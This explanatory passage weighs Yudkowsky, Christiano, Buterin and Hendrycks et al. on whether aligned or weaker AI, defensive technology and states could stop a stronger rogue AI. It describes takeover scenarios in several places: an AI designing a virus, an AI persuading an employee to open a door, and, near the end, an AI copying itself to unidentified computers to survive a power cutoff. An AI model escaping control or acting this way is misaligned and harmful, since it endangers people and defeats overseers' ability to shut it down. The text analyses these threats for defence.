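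Yudkowsky's example of an act on that scale was using an AI to melt all the world's advanced AI chips. An AI that could do this would have to invent technology that people don't understand and use it despite their resistance. If its goals were slightly wrong, it could kill everyone itself. Yudkowsky concluded that no AI can be weak enough to be safe and still strong enough to stop the others, partly because nobody had named a "pivotal weak act" that would stop them.

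A system can be very capable and still have few ways to act, which the argument overlooks by treating strength as a single quantity. Claude's ability to find flaws would be dangerous if an attacker used it, but the proofs it wrote can't hurt anyone. Software can check those proofs, so they are an exception to Yudkowsky's 2012 objection that people can't check a plan they don't understand. But most defence doesn't take the form of proofs. A theorem about an image library wouldn't stop an AI that designs a new virus or persuades an employee to open a door.

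In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that safety does not depend on one decisive act, because well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways. They could, for example, speed up safety research, demonstrate the risks convincingly, and take the easy opportunities that a rogue AI would otherwise use to grow. A rogue AI would then face many defenders with far more computing power than it had.

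This assumes that the gap in ability is small. Suppose a defender's AI has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw each time it looks. Fifty independent searches would find the flaw 99.5% of the time, so repeated searches can make up for a weaker model. But if the model can't recognise that kind of flaw at all, more searches won't help.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more weight on defensive technology. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software, and air filters and vaccines against pandemics. He later criticised the AI 2027 scenario because in it the leading AI becomes immensely powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve.

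Buterin's approach can tolerate a wider gap than Christiano's, because some defences don't depend on outthinking the attacker. A filter removes a virus from the air no matter who designed the virus, and a correct proof holds no matter how intelligent the attacker is. But the approach needs time. Fitting filters in most buildings would take years, and a country has to do it before it knows whether they will be necessary. The approach also assumes that people can foresee the main lines of attack, which gets harder as the attacker gets smarter.

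States have a different advantage, because they can act before a dangerous AI exists. They can prosecute people who release harmful agents, inspect data centres and cut off the supply of chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can also deter each other, because a country that tries to gain control through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres.

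Yudkowsky and Soares agree that governments could stop such a project, and they want an international ban on building superhuman AI. They dispute that a weaker AI would protect people once one exists. An official can order a data centre's power cut without being cleverer than the AI inside it, but he has to know that the project exists and act while the AI still depends on that building. If the AI has already copied itself to computers that nobody has identified, cutting the building's power won't stop it.
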